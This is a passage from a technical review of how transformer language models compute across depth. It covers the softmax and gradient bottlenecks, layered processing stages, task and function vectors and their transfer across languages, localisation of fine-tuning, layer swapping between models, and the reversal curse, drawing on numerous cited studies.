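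Newer results suggest the limit has little practical effect. Godey and Artzi prove that with only two dimensions, a model can give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random unembedding can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the top tokens. The unavoidable errors can then fall on tokens the model would hardly ever write.

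Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the rank limit on real text. Izzo counted which tokens came next in about 84,000 contexts from Pythia's training data, then fitted a vector of 2,560 numbers to each context and each token, without using a transformer to compute them. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia uses vectors of the same length, so the fit had the same rank limit.

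It matched the real frequencies far better than even the largest trained Pythia model, so the rank limit can't be the main cause of Pythia's errors on these contexts. But Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training, and Izzo leaves open whether such a good fit is possible for many more contexts.

### Does the same matrix slow down training?

Godey and Artzi argue that the unembedding causes a more serious problem during training. The loss gives a gradient for every logit, but the earlier layers receive only what passes back through the unembedding. Suppose the toy model gives Paris 0.72, Rome 0.27 and cat 0.01, and the text continues with "Rome". The gradient would lower the logit of Paris by 0.72, raise that of Rome by 0.73 and lower that of cat by 0.01. But any change to the final vector that lowers the logit of Paris raises that of cat by the same amount. The part of the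 gradient that would lower both together, which here is about half as long as the whole gradient, therefore cannot reach the earlier layers.

Real vocabularies have many more entries than the final vector has dimensions, so more of the gradient is lost. Godey and Artzi found that in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, about 95 to 99% of the gradient's length does not pass back. To test whether this affects training, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with identical layers but output matrices limited to ranks between 32 and 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model reached after 11 billion.

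Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, confirms that the gradient is compressed but disputes that this does harm. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the layers still trains the unembedding. When Murugan removed that part from the unembedding's update in a very small model, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89.

Restricting the rank of the output matrix limits both the predictions a model can express and the gradient its layers receive. Murugan separated these two effects in a model with 2.26 million parameters.

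| Change | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Half the rank for the gradient only | 0.06 |
| Half the rank for both predictions and gradient | 0.18 |

Most of the damage in this model therefore came from restricting the predictions. The proportions may differ in Godey and Artzi's experiment, which used models nearly a thousand times larger. Even the smaller increase shows only that removing part of the gradient that normally gets through is harmful, not that the layers would learn faster if they also received the part that doesn't.

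The two studies also disagree about an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. In Godey and Artzi's experiment, a model failed to learn this pattern when the vocabulary grew to 131,072 symbols, although each symbol appeared about 300 times on average. Murugan points out that each text contained 64 copies of its symbol, so a typical symbol appeared in only about five texts. In a simplified version of the task, repeating a symbol 64 times taught a small model no more than showing it once. The original model may therefore have failed because it saw too few separate examples of each symbol, not because of a poor gradient.

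Attempts to recover the missing part of the gradient have not helped so far. Godey and Artzi's preliminary fixes all slowed training, and none of Murugan's reliably beat the ordinary method. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a different design, with a second path for both predictions and gradients. If this design learns faster, researchers will still need to determine how much of the gain comes from the added gradient path and how much from the model's ability to express distributions that a single unembedding cannot.

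## Why does end-to-end training produce stages, and how sharp are they?

A layer's position restricts what it can do, even though the training loss doesn't specify a role for any layer. The first layer receives only token embeddings, so it can combine tokens but cannot use a word or concept that another layer has assembled. The last layer's output goes almost directly to the unembedding, so that output has to give the right token a high score. An abstraction that takes several layers to build and several more to use can only exist in between.

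All the layers have the same design, training data and loss, so the differences between them must come from their order. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) describes a pressure to build as full a representation of the text as possible, and a competing pressure, from the loss at the output, to narrow this down to a prediction.

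This reasoning explains where abstractions can form, but not whether a model needs them or whether their boundaries will be sharp. A network could perhaps rely on local word statistics at every depth. To find out what else matters, experimenters can train models on a language whose hidden structure they know exactly.

### An artificial language with hidden structure

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar with eight symbols at each level. Each sentence starts as one symbol at the top level. A rule replaces it with two or three symbols from the level below, each of those is replaced in the same way, and after three rounds the sentence is a string of 8 to 27 tokens. Each symbol has 2 rules that produce pairs and 16 that produce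 triples, all drawn at random. The model receives only the tokens and has to predict the last one from all the others.

The missing token is hard to predict because the same tokens can group in different ways. Suppose a sentence ends with "a", "b" and the missing token. If all three came from one hidden symbol, both "a" and "b" narrow down what is missing. If "a" belongs to the previous group, "b" and the missing token form a pair, and only "b" narrows it down. A quarter of all possible pairs and triples are grammatical, so accidental matches are common, and the last few tokens often don't show which grouping is right.

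The inside-outside algorithm solves this task optimally in two passes. The inside pass works up from the tokens and calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of text. The outside pass works back down, using the surrounding context to discard accidental matches and predict the missing token.

Parley trained on sentences that mixed pairs and triples equally, then tested on sentences made entirely of triples. About one in 8,000 training sentences has this form, and the grammar can produce more than 10^16 such sentences, so memorising sentences would not help. The test loss fell in steps, and at each step linear probes could recover another hidden symbol from the residual stream.

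| Training step examined | Hidden symbol the probes can now recover | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | None of the three tested | Use the last few tokens, but confuse pairs with triples |
| 16,384 | The one behind the next-to-last triple | Recognise that the sentence ends in a triple |
| 262,144 | The one behind the triple before that | Use two levels of the grammar |
| 2,097,152 | The one behind the first nine tokens | Use all three levels |

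The height of the first plateau follows from the grammar. Confusing pairs with triples adds roughly

`(1 - f) × ln 2`

to the loss, where f is the share of combinations that are grammatical. Two equally likely groupings would double the number of candidate tokens, which adds ln 2, and the factor 1 - f allows for tokens that fit both. With f at a quarter, the extra loss is about 0.52.

Early in training, the model finished its prediction within the first few layers, and the later layers added almost nothing. By the end of training, it used all its layers. In both 6-layer and 12-layer models, probes recovered the most abstract of the three symbols best from about the middle layer onwards, and the prediction of the last token then kept improving through the second half. This resembles the inside pass followed by the outside pass, as well as the three stages in real language models.

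### What the artificial language leaves open

When Parley trained only on sentences made of triples, this structure did not appear. These sentences all group their tokens in the same way, so the model has no ambiguity to resolve. In a three-layer model, each layer used one more level of the grammar than the layer before it. Training all the layers together is therefore not enough to produce an abstract middle followed by a long output phase. The data seem to matter too, perhaps because the model has to work out how the whole of an ambiguous sentence fits together before it can interpret the end.

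The comparison also changes the number of layers. The models that showed the two halves had 6 or 12 layers, and a three-layer model never fully learned the ambiguous language, even with wider vectors and a long training run. A 12-layer model trained only on triples would be a better control. Parley's models also learned to predict only the last token of each sentence, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict at every position, so training pushes its middle layers toward producing a next token throughout the text. The probes show that the hidden symbols are available but don't establish that the model uses them.

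Cheng and Antonello followed the same kind of change in an ordinary language model, Pythia 6.9B, using nine checkpoints from 1,000 to 143,000 training steps. They measured intrinsic dimension at every layer, using 10,000 short passages, and tested how well each layer predicted brain recordings from three people listening to podcasts. Both measures rose during training and came to peak at layer 13 of 32. The peak in intrinsic dimension moved between checkpoints before settling there.

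As training continued, the building phase took up fewer layers in Pythia, while useful computation spread to more layers in Parley's models. The two findings are compatible because Parley's early checkpoints had not yet learned the abstract symbols, whereas Pythia may have become more efficient at building features it already had. A larger or longer-trained model may therefore reach its most abstract representation relatively earlier, which would shift the border between the stages without removing it.

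### One running prediction?

According to a rival account, a model has no real stages, and each layer just makes a small correction to a running prediction. The shared residual stream makes this plausible, as does the finding that models tolerate deleting or swapping middle layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing internal vectors across layers. It concludes that most layers mainly make similar, incremental updates rather than assembling increasingly abstract representations from simpler ones.

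*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) sets out a way to test whether two layers work independently. Let `g_1(h)` and `g_2(h)` be the updates that the layers would write if each received the vector h. The later layer actually receives h plus the earlier layer's update, so the earlier layer changes its output by

`δ = g_2(h + g_1(h)) - g_2(h)`

If δ is zero, the later layer would have written the same thing without the earlier layer's update. In the toy model, the second layer adds (1.5, 0), which favours Paris. If it would add nothing without the first layer's update, δ is (1.5, 0), and producing that addition takes both layers.

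A nonzero δ rules out independent layers, but not the running-prediction account. Suppose each layer moves the logit of the right answer halfway from its current value to 4. Starting from 0, the first layer adds 2 and the second adds 1. Without the first layer, the second would have added 2, so δ is 1 - 2 = -1. The second layer's effect depends on the first, even though both apply the same rule.

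The contents of the middle layers are more informative. If these layers held only a rough version of the final prediction, they would contain only candidates for the next token. But Claude's middle layers represented "orange" as it copied a sentence about a painting, and it used an unspoken "spider" to answer "eight". Neither word was a candidate for the next token. These cases rule out the strict version of the rival account, in which the stream contains nothing but a prediction. Stages are compatible with a weaker version, in which most layers make small updates and some of those updates build intermediate results.

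### Common words first

The most detailed description of how predictions change with depth comes from Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models read passages from Wikipedia. After Pythia's first layer, the top token was one of the ten most common in English more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the model's final predictions.

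By the last layer, another token had replaced about 80% of these early guesses. When the first layer's guess was a fairly rare token, it nearly always changed. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". With little context, a common word such as "the" is the best guess, and later layers replace it as more information becomes available.

The guesses might come from the lens itself, since it is trained to turn whatever a layer contains into the best available prediction. To check this, the researchers trained another lens with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most common token. That token still appeared very often in the early layers, which makes it less likely that the guesses came from the lens but doesn't show that the model uses them.

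The predictions also settled at different depths for different words. Articles and other determiners first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average in Pythia and Llama 3 8B, compared with around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In both 32-layer models, the first token of a factual answer reached the top rank in a later layer when the answer had several tokens. For three-token answers in Pythia, such as "New York City", the first, second and third tokens did so at about layers 27, 20 and 12 on average.

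It makes sense that "City" would be easy to predict after "New York", but the early result for determiners is harder to interpret. A common word can be the top guess by default, before the model has used any of the context that makes it right. Gupta and colleagues also recorded when each token reached the top for the last time and found similar results, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a default guess that is never displaced reaches the top only once, early on.

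Another experiment gives causal evidence of a change partway through the model. Gupta and colleagues took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with one of the letters A to D when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it after a transition in the middle. The model apparently assembles the permitted answers in the first half and chooses among them in the second.

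The researchers describe this choice as reasoning, but the evidence for that is weak. On sentiment questions, Pythia on average favoured "positive" until the last layer, and on multiple-choice questions its top answer kept changing. The late layers could be comparing the options or just combining evidence from earlier layers. Either way, two phases in the same task are hard to explain if every layer makes the same kind of correction.

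### Do deep layers have much effect?

Some apparent differences between layers may come from how transformers normalise their vectors. In the original transformer, layer norm came after each update. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) notes that modern language models overwhelmingly put it before. Each layer then takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input, but adds its update to the unscaled stream, which keeps growing.

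If each layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the residual stream has length 10 after 100 layers, ignoring the embedding. The next update is then a tenth as long as the vector it joins. The following layer rescales the sum before using it, so the update changes that layer's input only slightly. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) explains that very deep layers can end up passing on their input almost unchanged. In its experiments, layers in deeper models were less useful on average and more interchangeable.

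Sun and colleagues named this problem "the curse of depth" in 2025. Their remedy, which *IMU-1* (2026) adopts for small language models, multiplies the output of layer norm in layer l by `1 / √l`. At layer 64, this shrinks the output to an eighth of its usual size. The scaling is meant to stop early updates from building up so much that they drown out later ones.

This could partly explain why the middle layers tolerate deletion, since removing a layer that changes little does little harm. But it fits the end of the network poorly. Lad and colleagues' models wrote their largest MLP updates there, so the models evidently learn to write larger updates where those are useful.

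The curse also seems to be gradual. In tests reported in *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, models with the usual normalisation kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. With Sun and colleagues' scaling, performance already declined beyond 96 layers. Most of the models in the stage studies have between 12 and 80 layers, so their deep layers probably still contribute something. Tenney and colleagues found an order from grammar to meaning in BERT, which normalises after each update, as the original transformer did, so at least that order doesn't depend on the modern practice of normalising before each update.

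### The same directions, different work

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a direction in the residual stream mostly means the same thing in early and late layers, which suggests that the stages don't each use their own internal code. As part of an Anthropic research programme, they moved the outputs of MLP neurons to other layers and found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

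One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that neurons in early layers respond to many unrelated phrases, because a neuron can add the same concept in response to each of them.

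The result conflicts with the idea that each stage has its own coordinate system, but layers could still do different work. In the toy model, (1, 0) can stand for Paris at every depth even if an early layer identifies France, a middle layer uses that to write (1, 0), and a late layer lowers the score of Rome. Conversely, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer while each layer made the same small correction. Stable coordinates therefore fit both the three-stage view and the running-prediction account.

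They do help explain why the logit lens works at intermediate layers and why a model can run a middle block twice. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) relies on both shared directions and differences between layers. Its error detector applies the same projection to the directions of vectors from six layers but keeps the layers' results separate. It avoids the earliest layers because they group tokens by surface form, and the last ones because they deal with the next token.

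*Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a vector has exactly the same meaning at every layer and in every prompt. Between the embedding and the unembedding, a vector affects the output only through the remaining layers, and what those layers do depends on the context. A vector added at layer 10 passes through more layers than the same vector added at layer 25, so its effect may differ. A neuron's meaning could still be fairly constant on average, even if its exact effect varied between layers and prompts.

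The J-lens results also suggest that the relations among the lens vectors change at the borders between stages. Gurnee and colleagues found blocks of layers in Claude using centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotation, so these relations must have changed; a change of coordinates alone would not have produced the blocks. Some of that change may come from noise, though. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that certain token positions contribute very noisy values to the average used to compute the J-lens. Their improved lens mostly discards these values and recovers hidden reasoning steps more reliably. Repeating the block analysis with it would show how much of the border between Claude's early and middle layers depends on the original lens.

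### Where does the middle end?

Studies give widely different answers. The table lists changes that could each mark the end of the middle stage, or the start of its gradual replacement by the output stage.

| Change | Model | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension peaks | Pythia 6.9B | 41% | Cheng and Antonello |
| Hidden grammar is fully decodable | Artificial-language models | About 50% | Parley |
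| MLPs stop taking over their neighbours' work | Pythia 1.4B, GPT-2 XL | About 50% | Lad and colleagues |
| Next-token loss begins to fall sharply | OPT 1.3B | 71% | Cheng and Antonello |
| English gives way to Chinese | Llama 2 70B | 88% | Wendler and colleagues |
| Next-token readout jumps | Claude | About 92% | Gurnee and colleagues |

Some of this spread reflects real differences between models. In OPT, the shift from building features to predicting the next token was sharp, and in Pythia it was more gradual. But the measures also track different events. A model can stop building new features well before its output prediction settles.

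Another possible marker is the depth at which a layer's work stops having much effect on later tokens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, estimated this for six open models by splitting the effects behind the J-lens according to how many tokens ahead they occur. A change's effect on the next token was at most a quarter of its effect at its own position. In every model, this ratio dropped about 60 to 70% of the way through the layers, and it was 3 to 6% in the deepest layers. These results deserve some caution because, by Elie's own account, an AI model ran the experiments almost autonomously, but they agree with what Csordás and colleagues found by skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B.

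Elie also warns that these measurements are averages over a collection of text and depend on which text is used. Since determiners and nouns settle about 15 layers apart in a 32-layer model, a border calculated from many tokens may not describe any one of them. An average can also blur a sharp transition. If half the tokens switch abruptly at layer 10 and the rest at layer 20, the average between those layers is halfway between the two states, even though no single token is.

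The obvious next experiment is to apply all these measures to the same models and texts. If the three-stage view is right, the markers should appear in a consistent order and tend to shift together from one model to another, though they need not coincide. If they shifted independently, "the middle stage" would mostly be a label for several unrelated trends.

Causal tests could provide stronger evidence against the view. Replacing Texas with California should change the answer only at depths where later layers can still look up a capital. If the swap worked equally well at every depth, including just before the unembedding, the model would not need to form the intermediate step before its output. A capable language model with no abstract middle stage, as in Parley's training on triples alone, would be a more direct counterexample.

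## Does a skill learned from few examples in the middle layers transfer?

Suppose a prompt gives four English words with their opposites and then asks for the opposite of a French word. If the middle layers represent concepts in a form shared across languages, the examples may only need to establish in those layers that the task is to find an opposite. The early layers would work out what the French word means, as usual, and the late layers would put the result into French. The general hypothesis is that a model can learn a skill from a few examples in one language or format and use it in others, as long as the skill operates on shared concepts.

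No single study tests this from end to end. The evidence comes from two different kinds of learning, and a result about one may not hold for the other. In in-context learning, the weights stay fixed, so whatever the model learns from the examples exists only in its internal vectors and is lost when the prompt ends. Fine-tuning changes the weights and leaves the examples out of the prompt.

### From examples to a vector

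In a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, dark →", the model has to work out the rule and apply it to "dark". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, separated these two steps. They ran a model on examples followed by a dummy query and saved the last arrow's vector at an intermediate layer. Then they gave the model a new query with no examples and replaced its arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. The dummy query matters because a vector saved from the real query might already contain the answer.

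Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this "task vector" preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without it, they reached only 10 to 20%. The vector could also override examples. When the prompt showed letters followed by the next letter of the alphabet, but the researchers inserted the vector for capitalising, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

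Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to a small number of attention heads. For antonyms, their method works like this (the probabilities are invented):

1. Run the model on many correct antonym prompts and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers, so that "hot" might be paired with "small". The model now gives "light", the right answer for "dark", a probability of only 0.10.
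3. Replace one head's output with its recorded average. If the probability of "light" rises to 0.40, that head's effect is 0.30.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of 448.
5. Add up the antonym averages of those heads. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

Todd and colleagues add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, such as "fast →". Suppose the method kept two heads, with average outputs of (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). Their sum is (0.6, 0.4), and adding it to a stream of (0.1, 0.9) gives (0.7, 1.3). Nothing in (0.6, 0.4) refers to "fast" or "slow", since it is a sum of averages over prompts about other words. The later layers have to compute "slow" by combining the vector with the model's information about "fast". Todd and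 colleagues therefore say that a function vector triggers a procedure and does not carry it out.

On six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation, adding the vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These figures include only the queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

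### Where the vector works

Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way through each model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Its effect dropped sharply when they added it in the late layers. This is good evidence that later layers need to act on the vector, because if it simply raised the scores of likely answers, it should work in the late layers too. Hendel and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in Llama models of three sizes.

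*From Compression to Expression* (2025) finds that task information is most compressed at one layer, where vectors from different prompts for the same task cluster most tightly. The vectors spread out again in later layers. More examples make the clusters tighter, and averaging the vectors from several prompts works better than using a single one. The model therefore seems to identify the task partway through and apply it in the layers that follow.

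The heads that carry this information are easy to confuse with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the two types as distinct but correlated. The distinction matters for transfer because literal copying helps little when the new query is in another language.

### Does the vector carry over to other formats and languages?

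Early results on transfer between prompt formats were encouraging. Todd and colleagues took the antonym vector from lists of word pairs and added it while GPT-J processed ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the antonym of x 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it. Across 20 other prompt layouts, the vectors for the six tasks raised average accuracy from about 6% to 40%, although accuracy varied a lot between layouts.

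Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, show that these vectors are less abstract than they seemed. They compared function vectors from English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. A concept's vector from word pairs was nearly at right angles to its vector from multiple-choice questions. Vectors for different concepts within one type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The vectors' direction therefore depended far more on format than on concept.

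The researchers also looked for heads that produced similar outputs for prompts involving the same concept, even when the prompts' formats differed. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. To compare the two kinds of vector, they mixed antonym pairs with English-to-French translations in one prompt and ended it with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B would normally translate the word. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most when they added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

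| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the function vector in the second row conveyed the idea of an opposite, along with an instruction to answer in French. Only the multiple-choice vector failed completely, because it made the model start a list of options.

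Concept vectors are closer to what the transfer hypothesis requires, but they usually had weaker effects, and almost none when the prompt contained no examples. They also come from different heads. The top 20 heads of each kind had between zero and four heads in common, depending on the model. So these models contain an abstract representation of "opposite", but the representation that mainly drives their in-context learning is tied to the format of the examples.

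For translation, the task seems to carry over better than the choice of language. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) took vectors from examples of English translated into French, German or Spanish. Adding each vector in the middle layers moved the correct translation up the model's ranking in other languages too, including Japanese and Hindi. Six to eight of the ten most important heads were the same for every translation direction. Removing the vector's direction from the stream made translation worse in several languages but changed scores on general benchmarks by at most a point or two.

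A word that climbs from 10,000th place to 5,000th still won't appear in the output, so a better ranking doesn't guarantee a correct translation. Laiyk and colleagues also tested only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Opiełka and colleagues found that French vectors pushed their two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, towards French answers but had little such effect in the smaller ones. Larger models may learn more from the examples, including which language to answer in.

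In the most direct cross-lingual test, *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3 8B a less mechanical task, naming the emotions expressed in sentences in five languages. On German sentences, the model scored 16.9 out of 100 without a vector, 41.9 with a vector from German examples and 44.1 with one from English examples. The language of the examples also made little difference for the other target languages. For this task, spreading the vector over several layers worked much better than adding it at one.

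But the emotion categories were the same in every language, so the vector may have helped partly by indicating what kind of word to answer with. In a harder version, the list of possible answers also included irrelevant ones such as colours and nationalities. The score on English sentences fell to 0.6, and a vector from English examples raised it to 48.6. We would expect this if the vector mainly made the model answer with an emotion. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the set of possible outputs, but that this information alone was not enough to reproduce the vectors' effect. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, the vectors did not fully replace examples in the prompt.

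### What a single vector leaves out

Some rules do not fit into one vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single example, formed by blending the original ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, learning from one example (u, v) amounts to building the matrix

`W = v u^T`

For any input x, `W x` is v multiplied by the number `u · x`, so every output points along v. Swapping the case of a letter requires `W a = A` and `W A = a`, so a and A must both point along v, and `A = c a` for some number c. Applying W twice gives `a = c² a`, so c is either 1 or -1. A matrix built from one example can therefore copy its input or reverse its sign, but it cannot perform any other two-way swap.

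Real language models aren't linear, so this proof doesn't strictly apply to them, but it predicted their failures well. The table gives accuracy for Llama 7B on two-way tasks.

| Task | Ten examples in the prompt | One task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Swap upper and lower case | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Swap singular and plural | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Give the antonym | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copy the letter | 1.00 | 0.98 |

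The vector changed case almost perfectly when the task went in only one direction, but when the task combined both directions, it still produced the right letter but chose the case more or less at random. Dong and colleagues explain the success with antonyms by treating opposites as a change of sign. A simpler explanation is that "find the opposite" is one instruction, whereas swapping case requires the model to check the case of each letter first.

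*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if using it gives higher accuracy than a prompt with no examples and close to the accuracy of the full prompt. By that standard, a task vector forms for capitalising letters but not for swapping their case. Some of what a model learns from examples must therefore lie outside a single task vector, probably spread over several positions. Consistent with this, inserting a different vector at each arrow of a four-example prompt raised Llama 13B's accuracy on two-way tasks from 67% to 73%.

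### Where fine-tuning makes its changes

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but a new skill may depend on very few of the changes. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 13 tasks such as judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases. They then combined the weights from before and after:

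`θ_new = γ θ_tuned + (1 - γ) θ_original`

For each weight, γ is 1 if the combined model keeps the fine-tuned value and 0 if it reverts to the original. An optimisation procedure searched for the smallest useful set of fine-tuned weights to keep, because choosing the weights that had changed most worked poorly. Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, were enough. In the setting with the least training data (64-shot), keeping only these weights gave an average accuracy of 87.7% on single-sentence tasks, compared with 89.1% for the fully fine-tuned model. On two-sentence tasks, the averages were 70.6% and 73.3%.

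This fits the idea that a small training set makes only a small adjustment to abilities the model already has. But the 8,500 weights could be scattered over the whole network, so the result doesn't show that the skill is in the middle layers. Also, with AdamW, a very common optimiser, no set of weights this small worked unless the researchers penalised changes to the weights during training.

Evidence about which layers change comes from larger training sets. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems and others on general instructions in another language, using 30,000 to 40,000 examples for each copy. Maths training left the first 16 of the 32 layers largely unchanged. Language training mostly changed the attention weights in the first and last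 few layers. This agrees with the finding by Salim and colleagues that learning Javanese mainly required the outer layers.

Panigrahi and colleagues found that the weights that change most may not be the ones that matter, so a better test is to restrict which layers are trained. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, did this while training four models on English maths problems. Training every layer raised average accuracy from 78.4% to 80.1%. Training all but the outer layers raised it to 79.8%, while training only the outer layers gave 78.2%. This supports a role for the middle layers, but the whole gain was less than two points.

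### Exchanging layers between two models

If maths training improves the middle layers in a way that doesn't depend on English, those layers should also work between the outer layers of a model tuned for Swahili. Bandarkar and colleagues built such hybrids by combining the middle layers of a maths-tuned model with the first few layers (five by default) and up to two of the last layers of a language-tuned model. They averaged the two models' embeddings and unembeddings. Neither model had seen maths problems in the target language during fine-tuning.

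The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems that people translated into several languages.

| Language | Original Llama | Language-tuned | Maths-tuned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.5% |

Maths training in English helped in every language even without a layer exchange, so some of the skill transferred by itself. The exchange added about three points in Swahili and Telugu, where the original model was weakest. In Bengali and Japanese, the default hybrid did worse than the maths-tuned model. Bandarkar and colleagues note that their Japanese-tuned models had hardly improved at Japanese, so the layers taken from them could add little.

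Methods other than the exchange also work. A single model trained on both Swahili and maths data averaged 32.1%, about the same as the hybrid. *MERGE³* (2025) blends whole models instead of exchanging layers, and reports that combining a maths model with a language model improved accuracy on translated maths problems by 10 to 20% over either model alone. In Bandarkar and Peng's larger comparison of four models and three languages, average accuracy was 19.0% originally, 20.4% after training on mixed data and 21.5% after layer exchange. These results show that layers from the two models are compatible, but that separating them by depth helps only modestly.

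Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, applied the idea to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained six copies of Qwen3 8B, each to reason in a different language, on about 10 billion tokens per language. That is far more than a few examples, but the experiment gives the clearest view of what the training changed. In layers 13 to 22, the changes for different languages pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. Near both ends of the model, they were much less similar.

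Moving layers 13 to 22 from the English model into the French one raised the French model's average score on five benchmarks from 72.4% to 74.7%, and it still reasoned in French. The same layers from the German or Chinese model brought no improvement. The English model may simply have learned a language-neutral skill better, so this result doesn't show that the middle layers contain something specifically English. It was the only clearly stronger model, scoring 77.0% on its own language's benchmarks, compared with 72.6% for the German model and 70.8% for the Chinese. It had also learned from the original texts, while the others had learned from machine translations.

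The Swahili results show how much the outer layers can limit transfer. The English model scored about 74% on questions in French, German or Spanish, with no training in those languages beyond Qwen's original training, but only 38% on questions in Swahili. When Lasbordes and colleagues placed its middle layers inside the Swahili model, the hybrid scored 69%, two points more than the Swahili model with its own middle layers. The English-trained layers could evidently handle Swahili problems when the outer layers could process and produce Swahili. The Swahili model also scored higher on English questions (72%) than on Swahili ones (67%), although it reasoned in Swahili both times and was fine-tuned on no English questions. This again suggests that much of the difficulty lies in understanding the question.

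### Facts that stay where the model learned them

Newly trained facts transfer much less well than maths does. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could not then name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. The same problem appears with real facts. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions that asked for a celebrity's parent, such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33% of the reversed questions, such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

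A shared concept of Hawthorne doesn't prevent this, because retrieving a fact depends on where the retrieval starts. Geva and colleagues found that early and middle MLPs add information about a subject at the last token of its name. Training on the Hawthorne sentence teaches the model to predict the title after the name. It doesn't teach the model to produce the name when the title comes first, and the mask prevents the vectors at "Hawthorne" from using the title that follows. When the statement is in the prompt, attention can link the name and the title in either direction, and models can usually reverse the statement.

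Facts can also remain tied to a language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman et al., 2025) tested models with questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Models often answered correctly in that language but failed when the same question was in another. The models learned these facts in pretraining, so the failures don't directly measure learning from few examples, but they show that a shared space for concepts doesn't guarantee that a model can recall a fact in every language.

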